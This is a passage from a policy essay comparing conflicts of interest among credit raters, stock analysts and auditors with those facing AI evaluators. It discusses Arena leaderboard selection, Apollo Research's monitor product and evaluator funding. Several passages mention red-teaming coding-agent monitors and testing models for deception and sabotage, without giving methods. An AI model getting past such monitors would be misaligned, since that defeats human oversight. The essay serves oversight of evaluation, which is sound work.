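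Evidence from ordinary corporate bonds is less settled. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied a third agency, Fitch, whose share of bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings under more and less competition. Where Fitch's share was one standard deviation higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better (for example, A instead of A-minus), or about one in nine with stricter controls.

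The ratings also became less informative. In one of Becker and Milbourn's tests, companies rated junk were 7.7 times as likely as better-rated companies to default within three years when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Ratings shopping cannot explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. They think competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, which in the model above means a smaller *R*.

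But Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Competition may also have different effects when someone other than the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition had good effects on stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors.

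There is also some evidence of plain ratings shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse ratings from other agencies. Griffin and colleagues object that the data end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Also, more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, so issuers had less opportunity to hide one.

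For CDOs, the evidence supports catering better than shopping. The two are hard to separate completely, since an agency has little reason to cater to a client that can't shop. Requiring issuers to disclose every rating they requested would expose shopping, but it would not reveal that all the agencies had lowered their standards together.

### How much the conflict explains

Besides conflicts of interest, the American housing market was a large part of why the ratings failed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 64% of all downgrades of structured securities in 2007 and 2008 were in deals backed by home equity loans or first mortgages. They also examined CDOs built from other securities. About 70% of the contents were mortgage-backed or home equity securities, and about three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. Such a pool may hold thousands of loans and still be one large bet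 on house prices. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard thesis based on 735 CDOs of this kind, attributes their poor performance mainly to low-quality housing debt from 2006 and 2007.

The agencies' models were also poor at measuring that bet, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same errors. Benmelech and Dlugosz consider over-reliance on models that missed economy-wide correlation one of the main causes of the disaster, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal. CDOs were so alike that one mistake in a model affected many of them. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) found in simulations that badly specified models and a short data history could account for part of the mispricing.

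Regulation added to the demand for high ratings. Banks and insurers needed less capital if they held highly rated securities, and some pension funds could not buy anything else. These rules help explain why issuers wanted high ratings, but they are a weaker explanation for why issuers wanted AAA specifically. Money market funds, for instance, could buy securities in any of the top three categories, yet banks created far more AAA tranches than AA ones. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors thought of AAA as riskless.

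The causes of the losses made each other worse, and these studies don't show how much each contributed. But Griffin and Tang's result gives a rough idea of the agencies' part. If the agency they studied had followed its model and its own standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. The model's errors can't account for this large difference, because the agency created it by departing from the model. The agencies later cut many structured securities below BBB, to junk, so even ratings that followed the models would often have been too high. The housing slump and the flaws in the models have to explain that further drop.

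The comparison covers CDOs rated by one agency, and the conflict may have mattered less for simpler mortgage securities. But the comparison is enough to reject the defence that the agencies merely failed to foresee a fall in house prices.

### Choosing among evaluators, tests and versions

An AI developer could shop in the same way, by giving several evaluators early access under nondisclosure agreements and then citing only the most reassuring report. This is harder for specialised tests, because evaluators are scarce and there may be only one to ask. Developers have more freedom to choose which tests to report. Suppose two models are equally good and each wins on five of ten benchmarks. If one developer publishes only the five its model won, readers will see that model winning every comparison.

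Unlike an issuer seeking a high rating, an AI developer usually wants a low score on a safety test. If it picks the lowest of several honest estimates of how much a model could help a bomb-maker, that estimate will tend to be too low. Without settled methods, the estimates can vary widely, which by Skreta and Veldkamp's reasoning gives the developer more to gain from choosing among them.

Evaluators still face pressure to cater to developers even when evaluators are scarce. The rating agencies depended on about a dozen arrangers for most of their subprime business, and evaluators of frontier models depend on even fewer developers. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the fee *f* could stand for anything the evaluator would lose by being strict, including access to the developer's next AI model.

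The reputational side of the inequality looks weaker for AI than it was for bonds. Events rarely expose a lenient finding on catastrophic risk, so *p* is very small, and even a valuable reputation does little to deter leniency. Many evaluators will still resist the pressure to be lenient. The agency in the model cares only about profit, whereas a nonprofit evaluator may exist because its staff worry about these risks.

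Someone commissioning an evaluation can prevent most of the selection by fixing the evaluator, the tests and the model version before anyone sees a result. Someone who relies on the result later can ask the developer for a written list of every outside evaluator it approached, every test it ran and every version it tested, including work stopped early. A refusal to provide the list is also informative. If the developer says it asked three evaluators and published one result, the reader at least knows that the result is probably flattering.

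Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a finding apply only to the version and conditions that the evaluator examined, and that evaluators reassess the model when the developer updates it. Otherwise, a developer could have one version tested and release another.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of selection in AI involves the leaderboard Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors ask questions and vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the operator turns the votes into scores. Developers care about these scores because customers, investors and journalists follow the ranking.

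Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's ranking favoured a few large companies. Arena let some developers privately test several variants of an unreleased model and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. A developer can use such data to train its next model to please Arena's visitors.

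If all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good and their errors independent, luck alone would have made the top score about two standard errors too high on average. The variants surely differed in quality, so part of any gain from choosing among them would have been real. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck separately by submitting identical copies of one model, which received different scores.

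Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't weaken the statistical argument.

Arena's operators replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading statements. They said they had disclosed private testing more than a year earlier, that any developer could submit models, and that it was not unfair for one to submit more than another. They also saw no sense in one of the study's main recommendations, which was to publish scores for models the public could not use.

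The reply addresses fairness between developers better than it addresses accuracy for readers. Letting every developer pick its best result is fair to those that have the resources to do so, but it still inflates the scores. Arena has one good defence that the rating agencies lacked. If it keeps collecting votes after a model's release and gives little weight to the earlier ones, the part of the score that came from luck will gradually disappear.

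When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised second place on the leaderboard for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower when Arena added it. New votes could not correct the advertised score, because it belonged to a different model. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected of developers. Arena then revised its policies to make the rankings fairer and easier to reproduce. After the study appeared, it also said it would change how it chose which models to show voters.

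These changes address the mislabelled version and the uneven share of data, but developers can still test many variants privately and release the one that does best. Arena has also changed from a university research project into a venture-backed company that now sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks.

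## Separating evaluation from sales and advice

An evaluator that also sells to the developers it judges, as Arena does, can profit from a favourable result even if nobody pays for the result itself. American stock research had the same problem in the 1990s, and regulators tried to solve it by separating analysts from the bankers whose sales they helped.

### How banking paid for stock research

A bank that underwrites a share issue earns a fee for organising the sale of a company's new shares to investors. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, report that analysts' pay depended partly on their reputation among investors and partly on the revenue they brought in, which was easiest to measure in underwriting. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could get bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts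 who didn't.

Companies chose banks partly for their analysts. In surveys of executives who had taken companies public in the 1990s, about 75% called the research department and its analyst key factors in choosing an underwriter. Companies could expect friendly coverage from the bank they chose. A Morgan Stanley memo, which the Wall Street Journal published in 1992, described a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

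Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. They compared buy recommendations from the bank that led each sale with those from other brokerages. The returns below are averages, measured against companies of similar size.

| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Buy recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the 30 days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
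| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Recommendations from underwriters' analysts did much worse than those from other analysts, even though an underwriter inspects a company before selling its shares, which could have given its analysts better information. Poor skill at picking shares doesn't explain the gap alone, because at 12 of 14 large brokerages, recommendations of other banks' clients did better than recommendations of the brokerage's own clients.

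These returns don't prove that any analyst lied. An analyst who has helped bring a company to market has reasons to believe in it, and may sincerely recommend its shares when they fall. Keeping analysts out of the sale would help whether they are lying or sincere.

Investors seem to have allowed for some of the bias, since prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation, though the difference was not statistically significant. Michaely and Womack concluded that investors didn't allow for all of it. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that the market did discount conflicted advice properly. Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argued that the conflict was useful because favourable research let banks signal good inside information that securities law made risky to state openly. The poor returns on underwriters' recommendations are hard to reconcile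 with Spindler's argument, at least for 1990 and 1991.

### What the 2003 settlement required

Ten banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement in April 2003, and two more accepted much the same terms in 2004. The first ten paid $487.5 million in penalties and gave up $387.5 million in gains, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). They also committed $432.5 million to independent research and $80 million to investor education. Two star analysts, Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget, together paid about $19 million, based on the total in the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*.

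The SEC's *Addendum A*, in the version Deutsche Bank accepted in 2004, barred the banks' research departments from reporting to their banking departments at any level. The two department heads could answer to the same person only if that person had no direct responsibility for banking. Senior managers had to set the research budget without input from bankers and without regard to banking revenue. The audit committee, or a similarly independent group, had to check each year that they had done so.

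Bankers also lost their say in analysts' pay and performance reviews. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measurable quality and accuracy, such as how their ratings compared with the shares' later performance. The bank had to write down its criteria in advance and record the reasons for each decision.

Analysts could no longer help pitch for banking business or attend road shows, where a company and its bankers promote a share issue. A banker who wanted an analyst's opinion of a possible deal had to ask through research management or with a lawyer or compliance officer present, a practice called chaperoning.

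Bankers had no say in which companies the analysts covered. If a bank stopped covering a company, it had to publish a final report and explain why, which made it harder to drop a client quietly instead of downgrading it. The front page of every report had to warn readers that the bank did or sought business with companies it covered. Every quarter the bank had to publish its analysts' ratings and forecasts so that outsiders could check how accurate they had been.

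For five years, each bank also had to offer its customers free research from at least three outside firms, and an independent consultant procured that research. A monitor then checked whether the bank followed the rules. The bank paid the monitor but could not dismiss it without SEC staff's approval. During the review and for three years afterwards, the monitor could not take any other work from the bank.

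The settlement still left research and banking inside one company. Analysts' pay could rise with the profits of the whole bank, and an academic told the GAO that banking could be a major source of those profits. A consumer group said only banning companies from doing both would remove the conflict. Investor advocates pointed out that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. However, inspectors found few serious breaches. They checked compliance with the settlement 36 times from 2005 to 2010 and found problems in eight cases, mostly faulty disclosures. At one bank, the barrier against electronic messages between the two departments had failed for nearly nine months.

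### How the settlement ended

The settlement provided for general rules to replace it. The duty to supply independent research ended for most of the banks in July 2009, and in 2010 a court removed terms that mostly duplicated industry rules. FINRA, the body through which US brokerages regulate themselves, introduced a broader rule on research in 2015. The banks asked to end the remaining terms in 2025, and the SEC consented on December 5, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Robert Cook's *Time to Move On* reports that the court has since approved the request.

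FINRA's Rule 2241 keeps most of the separation and also covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement. Bankers still may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. The main change is that conversations between bankers and analysts no longer require a chaperone. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks had argued that FINRA's approach allows harmless conversations as long as firms manage the conflict.

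Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision, citing a 2014 case in which an analyst at a firm outside the settlement improperly solicited business from Toys "R" Us, which was planning a share sale. Cook, who runs FINRA and was therefore defending its own rules, replied that FINRA had also punished several firms inside the settlement over the same share sale, so the settlement had not prevented the misconduct. FINRA's rules, which also forbade the conduct, had not prevented it either.

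### What separation achieved

The ratio of buy to sell recommendations fell from a peak of 35:1 to 3:1 by June 2003. That drop overstates the effect of the reforms, because the share of buy recommendations had been falling since mid-2000, when the internet boom was ending. A more useful comparison is between analysts whose banks had business with a company and analysts whose banks did not.

In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that after the reforms, analysts with a banking tie were no longer more likely to rate the company favourably, though they remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative. Many brokerages had also replaced a five-step scale with a three-step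 one, so analysts could express their views less precisely. Staff at one investment institution told the GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

The best evidence on what caused the change comes from *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017), which compares each analyst's ratings from 1998 to 2009 with the median rating for the same share. Before the settlement, analysts at all kinds of banks favoured their employers' clients. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks that had settled but stayed strong at the others. The bias that remained at the settling banks came from analysts hired before the settlement, while their replacements showed none.

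Banks outside the settlement also had to separate research from banking under industry rules, though these were less strict in some respects. Larocque concludes that those rules were largely ineffective and that punishment made biased research more costly for the settling banks. The study can't fully distinguish the effect of the punishment from that of the stricter terms, because the same 12 banks received both. Still, it suggests that a written policy of separation does little if nobody expects a penalty for breaking it. The findings also make it harder to judge the end of the settlement. All brokerages now depend on FINRA's rules, whose predecessors performed poorly in this study, but the data stop six years before Rule 2241.

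Analysts later found another way to single out favourites, by marking some shares as "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that the companies picked were more likely to be banking clients. Top picks also had greater investment value than ordinary buy recommendations, so a business tie doesn't always make advice worse. But only institutional investors, not individuals, could tell good top picks from bad ones.

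The independent research did not last. Time (2009) reported that 60 to 70 firms had been selling research under the settlement, bringing in nearly $90 million a year. The banks had done little to advertise the research to their customers. As the money ran out, one research firm moved into investment banking, and three others joined a scheme to cover small companies that paid for the coverage. Both moves brought back the kind of conflict the money was meant to prevent. By 2012, spending on independent research was on course to fall 24% below its 2008 level, according to a Reuters report summarised in Posner's *Independent Analyst Research Fades*.

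### Auditors who also sold advice

Congress took a similar approach to auditors after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a listed company's auditor from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and management work. An auditor that provided these services could end up checking its own work or acting as part of the client's management. The auditor may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

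Research was divided on whether advisory fees had corrupted audits. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought relatively more advice from their auditors. These companies made larger accounting adjustments that depended on managers' judgement, and they more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

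In the same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found a more reassuring result in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They studied financially distressed companies, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the business might not survive. Auditors who earned more from advice were no less likely to give the warning.

Both results could be right. If a company fails soon after its auditor gave no warning, investors will notice and may sue, so the auditor has a strong reason to be honest. A generous accounting adjustment is much less likely to be discovered. Fees for advice might therefore affect small judgements but not the most visible ones. But fees could not be assigned at random in either study, and companies with aggressive managers may both manipulate their profits and buy more advice.

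Most AI evaluations are more like the accounting adjustments than the survival warning, because they involve many small choices about prompts, scoring and time limits, and outsiders can rarely show later that a choice was too generous. This is a reason to strictly limit evaluators' other business, even though the audit evidence is mixed.

### Rules for AI evaluators

A client can write most of the financial rules into an evaluation contract.

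| Rule in finance | Equivalent for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| Auditors may not design a client's financial systems. | The evaluator does not design fixes, monitoring tools or training data for a system it will test. |
| A settlement monitor could take no other work from the bank for three years. | The evaluator sells the developer no products or deployment consulting during the evaluation or for a fixed period afterwards. |
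| Analysts may not pitch for banking business. | Nobody on the evaluation team takes part in selling the organisation's other services. |
| Bankers have no say in analysts' pay. | Staff pay does not depend on product sales or on whether the developer renews its contract. |
| Research does not report to banking. | The head of evaluation does not report to anyone who runs the product or consulting business. |
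| A bank that stops covering a company must explain why. | An evaluator that stops testing a developer says so publicly and gives the reason. |

These rules need to cover the evaluator's parent company and affiliates, or a business could move its consulting into a sister firm and keep selling it. The ban on deployment consulting would most affect large consultancies such as Accenture.

The rule on fixes is the hardest to write because a good vulnerability report explains how to reproduce the problem, which often makes the solution obvious. Auditors face the same difficulty. They may tell a client that its financial controls are weak, but they may not build new ones. An AI evaluator could likewise describe a fault and answer questions about it, then leave the developer to design the repair. If the evaluator helps with the repair, someone else should test the result.

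Evaluators have so few clients that every lost renewal will affect them, even if no bonus depends on it, so pay needs particular care. The settlement's alternative was to pay analysts partly for accuracy, but that is difficult to copy when events rarely show whether an evaluation was right. An evaluator could instead reward work that a second team reproduces.

### Apollo Research's two businesses

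Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, would break some of these rules. It used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that investors had funded a separate product arm. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it expected growing demand for its evaluations and research, which a nonprofit would struggle to meet.

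Apollo Research's product, Watcher, checks what AI coding agents are about to do and blocks risky actions. Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* page lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the agents Watcher works with. Apollo also evaluates the models behind such agents. In July 2026 it reported on its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

Apollo has also red-teamed the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their coding agents. It tested OpenAI's monitors in September 2026 and is now working with the company to reduce the vulnerabilities it found, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*.

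Apollo might go easy on a developer that buys Watcher. It describes its customers as "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises" and does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among them, so it might lose few sales today by promising not to sell Watcher to developers it evaluates. It could lose more later, because it said in January that it would give priority to companies at the frontier of building or using agents.

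Apollo may also have a reason to be too harsh. The developers' built-in monitors do a similar job to Apollo's Watcher, so a report that they are weak could help Apollo sell Watcher. Rules copied from the analyst settlement would not address this, because they are meant to prevent overly favorable reports. A client can address it by hiring a different evaluator to test products that compete with the first evaluator's own. METR, which has red-teamed part of Anthropic's monitoring system, could do this work.

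Apollo's help with OpenAI's vulnerabilities would be acceptable if Apollo only explained what it found. If Apollo designs the repairs, it should not also declare the repaired monitor safe.

The management structure is a clearer problem. Apollo Research lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product". If Hobbhahn runs the product business directly, the head of evaluation could not report to him under the terms the banks accepted in 2003. To meet those terms, Apollo would need to put someone else in charge of the product or have the evaluation team report to an independent director.

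Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the company to charging market rates, refusing payment that depends on results and taking no grants or investments from developers. Staff with a personal conflict must step aside. One of Apollo's three board seats belongs to a "mission director", first held by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The mission director can object to a decision, but the other two directors can outvote him. These safeguards also address payment for evaluations more directly than the sale of a related product.

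Developers' goodwill has commercial value to Apollo even without a contract for Watcher. Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and an OpenAI co-founder. None of this is evidence that Apollo has distorted a finding, but a reader who wants to know how badly a developer's built-in monitor performs should look for a second opinion from an organisation that doesn't sell monitors.

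### What separation would cost

Strict separation could leave evaluators with less money and fewer skilled people. After the settlement, analysts' pay fell and many left the banks. The number of analysts at Wall Street firms dropped 30% to 995 between 2001 and the end of 2005, according to Euromoney's *Inside Investment*. The end of the internet boom must explain some of that. Cook also cites a 2022 SEC staff study that found research coverage was shrinking, especially for smaller companies, and he attributes the trend to several causes. If AI evaluators lost their other income, the tests that few people pay for would probably disappear first.

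Other work also teaches evaluators things they need to know. Someone who has built a monitor and watched it fail in real companies is likely to be good at finding faults in other monitors. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can gather expertise in deception and spread it across several developers, because no developer needs it to build its products. A rule that made an evaluator choose between research, products and testing would break up some of that expertise.

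Small evaluators would also struggle to copy the banks' internal barriers. A team as small as Apollo's can't easily keep two departments from talking or give each its own compliance staff. Kalkar and colleagues expect future verification organisations to range from established firms to individual consultants, who have no departments to separate. For organisations this small, it is more realistic to restrict which clients they serve than how they organise their staff.

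The restriction could be fairly narrow. An evaluator should sell nothing else to a developer it evaluates, and it should not test its own repairs or products that compete with its own. It could still sell tools and advice to companies it does not evaluate, if it discloses that business. Apollo could keep selling Watcher to ordinary businesses while it tests OpenAI's models for deception, but someone else would have to test OpenAI's monitor.

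Even the narrow rule would be expensive for an evaluator whose best potential customers are the developers. If it can't sell them products or consulting, it will depend more on income from evaluation, much of which may come from the same developers.

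## Deciding who pays

An evaluator that gives up its other business still needs somebody to pay for the evaluation. The payer could be the developer, the people who use the findings, the whole industry through a compulsory levy, the government or a charitable donor.

| Payer | What it wants | How much it can pay | How long the money lasts | Who might capture the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A quick and favourable report | Enough to test all its own models | Until the developer prefers another evaluator | The developer |
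| Users of the findings | Accuracy, unless they already have a stake in the answer | Little, because others can use the findings free | As long as subscribers renew | The largest subscribers |
| Compulsory levy | Companies want a low bill but can't withhold it over a bad report | An amount that grows with the industry | Indefinitely, once it is law | The body that approves the budget, or the industry through lobbying |
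| Government | Public safety, but also a successful national industry | A great deal, if politicians give it priority | Until the next budget or election | Ministers and officials |
| Philanthropy | Whatever the donor cares about | Tens of millions of dollars so far | Until the donor's interests change | Donors and people who share their outlook |

### When S&P began charging issuers

Bond ratings offer an unusually direct test of how much it matters who pays. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while different parties paid them.

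*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A general improvement in bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings and left the gap unchanged, so the change of payer is the most likely explanation.

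S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or that had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

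A higher rating can also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same period and argued that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. More optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher profits later, and the agencies that charged issuers became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults. Flattery alone can't easily explain this improvement, but ratings rose for the bonds with the highest fees, which better information doesn't obviously explain. S&P may have learned more from its new clients and also given the important ones the benefit of the doubt.

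The information argument is weaker for AI because a developer can give evaluators access without paying them, as METR's work shows. Whoever sets up an evaluation can therefore ask the developer for access and seek funding elsewhere.

### What happens when users pay

A few rating agencies still charge investors. The best known is Egan-Jones, a small American firm founded in 1995. Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia thinks this happened because S&P became more worried about its reputation.

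Becker and Milbourn found the opposite effect when Fitch, which issuers pay, took business from S&P and Moody's. A second evaluator may therefore do more good if a different party pays it. In China, nine established agencies inflated their ratings less after 2010, when an agency funded partly by investors and partly as a public utility entered the market, according to research cited in *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023).

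The evidence is less clear on whether the investor-paid ratings are themselves better. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to reflect default risk, and Rapid Ratings ranked companies' credit risk more accurately. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of charging produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

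These differences suggest that an agency's skill matters as well as its payer. Lucas (2023) makes this case in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, using S&P's behaviour after the market for subprime mortgage bonds collapsed in 2007. Banks had almost stopped issuing these bonds, so S&P could win few new fees by inflating its ratings. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS named 257 bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade (BBB- or better).

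Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill because the agency had made good money for decades without needing much skill. Other possible explanations are that S&P was slow to admit its earlier mistakes or reluctant to upset banks that brought it other business. Lucas also wrote some of the UBS research used as the benchmark. Still, changing who pays won't make a weak evaluator competent, so whoever pays should also check the evaluator's past work.

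### Why investor-paid ratings stayed small

S&P and Moody's together issued about 82% of the ratings from US credit rating agencies, according to an SEC count that Egan-Jones quotes in a press release. If investors can get useful ratings by paying for them, it may seem odd that so few do.

The main obstacle is that findings leak to people who haven't paid. Suppose a report costs $1 million to produce and is worth $100,000 to each of 50 companies. Together they would gain $5 million from it, but each would rather let the others pay. The evaluator may not find even the ten buyers it needs to cover its costs.

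*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models this problem. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings, and investors who don't buy them risk being left with the worse bonds. But investor-paid ratings never take over the market, because some investors free-ride on those who pay, and issuers and their agencies adapt to the competition. The second set of ratings is also wasteful in the model because it duplicates work. Xia's results suggest that some duplication is worthwhile if it makes the first agency more careful.

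An AI evaluator could protect its sales by releasing its reports only to subscribers. That may be acceptable for a report on which model best handles insurance claims. But restricting access would defeat the purpose of a warning that a model can help someone make a weapon, because most of the people in danger are not subscribers.

Users of a rating can also benefit from an inaccurate one. An investor who owns a bond gains if its rating rises, while one who has bet against it gains if the rating falls. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official registration. The firm had said it didn't know whether its subscribers held such positions, but its staff knew about some of them. In at least three cases this information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst.

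Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li tested whether such knowledge affects judgement (*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They gave graduate business students the output of a credit model and told them whether an important client would gain or lose if the company did well. The students gave higher ratings when the client would gain. The bias was smaller when the students knew that most of the company's other investors were sophisticated. Students are imperfect stand-ins for professional analysts, but they showed the bias even though the client was imaginary.

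Regulation can bias a whole group of users in the same direction, since a generous rating lets an insurer hold less capital. An SEC staff report (2025) says that insurers commonly use private ratings, which agencies don't publish, to work out their capital requirements. Egan-Jones and KBRA issue most private ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors who want more income without holding more capital.

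The same could happen in AI if a good evaluation lowered a company's insurance premium or legal liability. A business that had already built its products on a model would then want the model to pass. Users can be better trusted to pay for evaluations before they have chosen a model, when an inaccurate result would cost them money.

### How the audit overseer collects its fee

A compulsory levy solves the free-rider problem by making everyone pay. The US has used one since the Enron scandal to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It works as follows:

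1. The PCAOB proposes a budget, which the SEC must approve. The fee can't exceed the expenses that the law lets the PCAOB recover. For 2026 the budget was $362.1 million and the fee $306.0 million, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*.
2. The PCAOB splits the fee between companies that issue securities, which owed $280.3 million for 2026, and brokers and dealers, which owed $25.7 million.
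3. It divides the companies' part by market value. A company's share is its average market value over the previous year, divided by the total for all the companies that pay. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less generally pay nothing. Investment funds pay only above $500 million, and only a tenth of their value counts. A company with 1% of the total would have owed about $2.8 million for 2026.
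4. Payment is due 30 days after the invoice, and late payers owe interest at 6% a year. With a few exceptions, an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its fee is overdue, as the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain.

The last rule makes the fee hard to avoid, because listed companies need an audit opinion for their official filings. Large companies pay most of the cost. In an early round of bills, nearly two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 owed 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

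The law allows the PCAOB to collect only as much from the fee as it needs for its own work, which is to register audit firms, set standards, inspect audits and punish misconduct. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the original conflict of interest remains, but the PCAOB, which is funded separately, checks the auditors' work.

A levy that also paid for the audits would have to raise far more money. Koivula and Tlaie put the average audit fee for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even at $10 million each, those 500 audits would cost $5 billion a year, about 16 times the PCAOB's fee, and thousands of smaller companies need audits too. The case for a levy that pays for the evaluations themselves is stronger in AI, which has only a handful of frontier developers.

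A levy protects an overseer from pressure by the companies that pay it, but a government that controls the overseer's budget can still put pressure on it. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the PCAOB cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% and planned to lose 47 of its 864 posts by the end of the year. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). In November the PCAOB approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). These cuts may be sensible economies, but a government that disliked an AI evaluator's findings could use its control over the budget to weaken the evaluator.

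### A common fund for AI evaluations

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year for the largest companies, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five such companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million a year in total, and the amount would grow as they built more data centres. Donors could also give to the fund.

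The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so no developer could punish a harsh report by cancelling a contract. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference and penalties for developers that retaliate.

The plan is less secure than the PCAOB's fee because it begins as a voluntary agreement. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. A developer that disliked the fund's work could leave, and the others might threaten to follow. A law could prevent this by collecting the money as the PCAOB does, for example by forbidding evaluators to issue a required report on a developer that hasn't paid.

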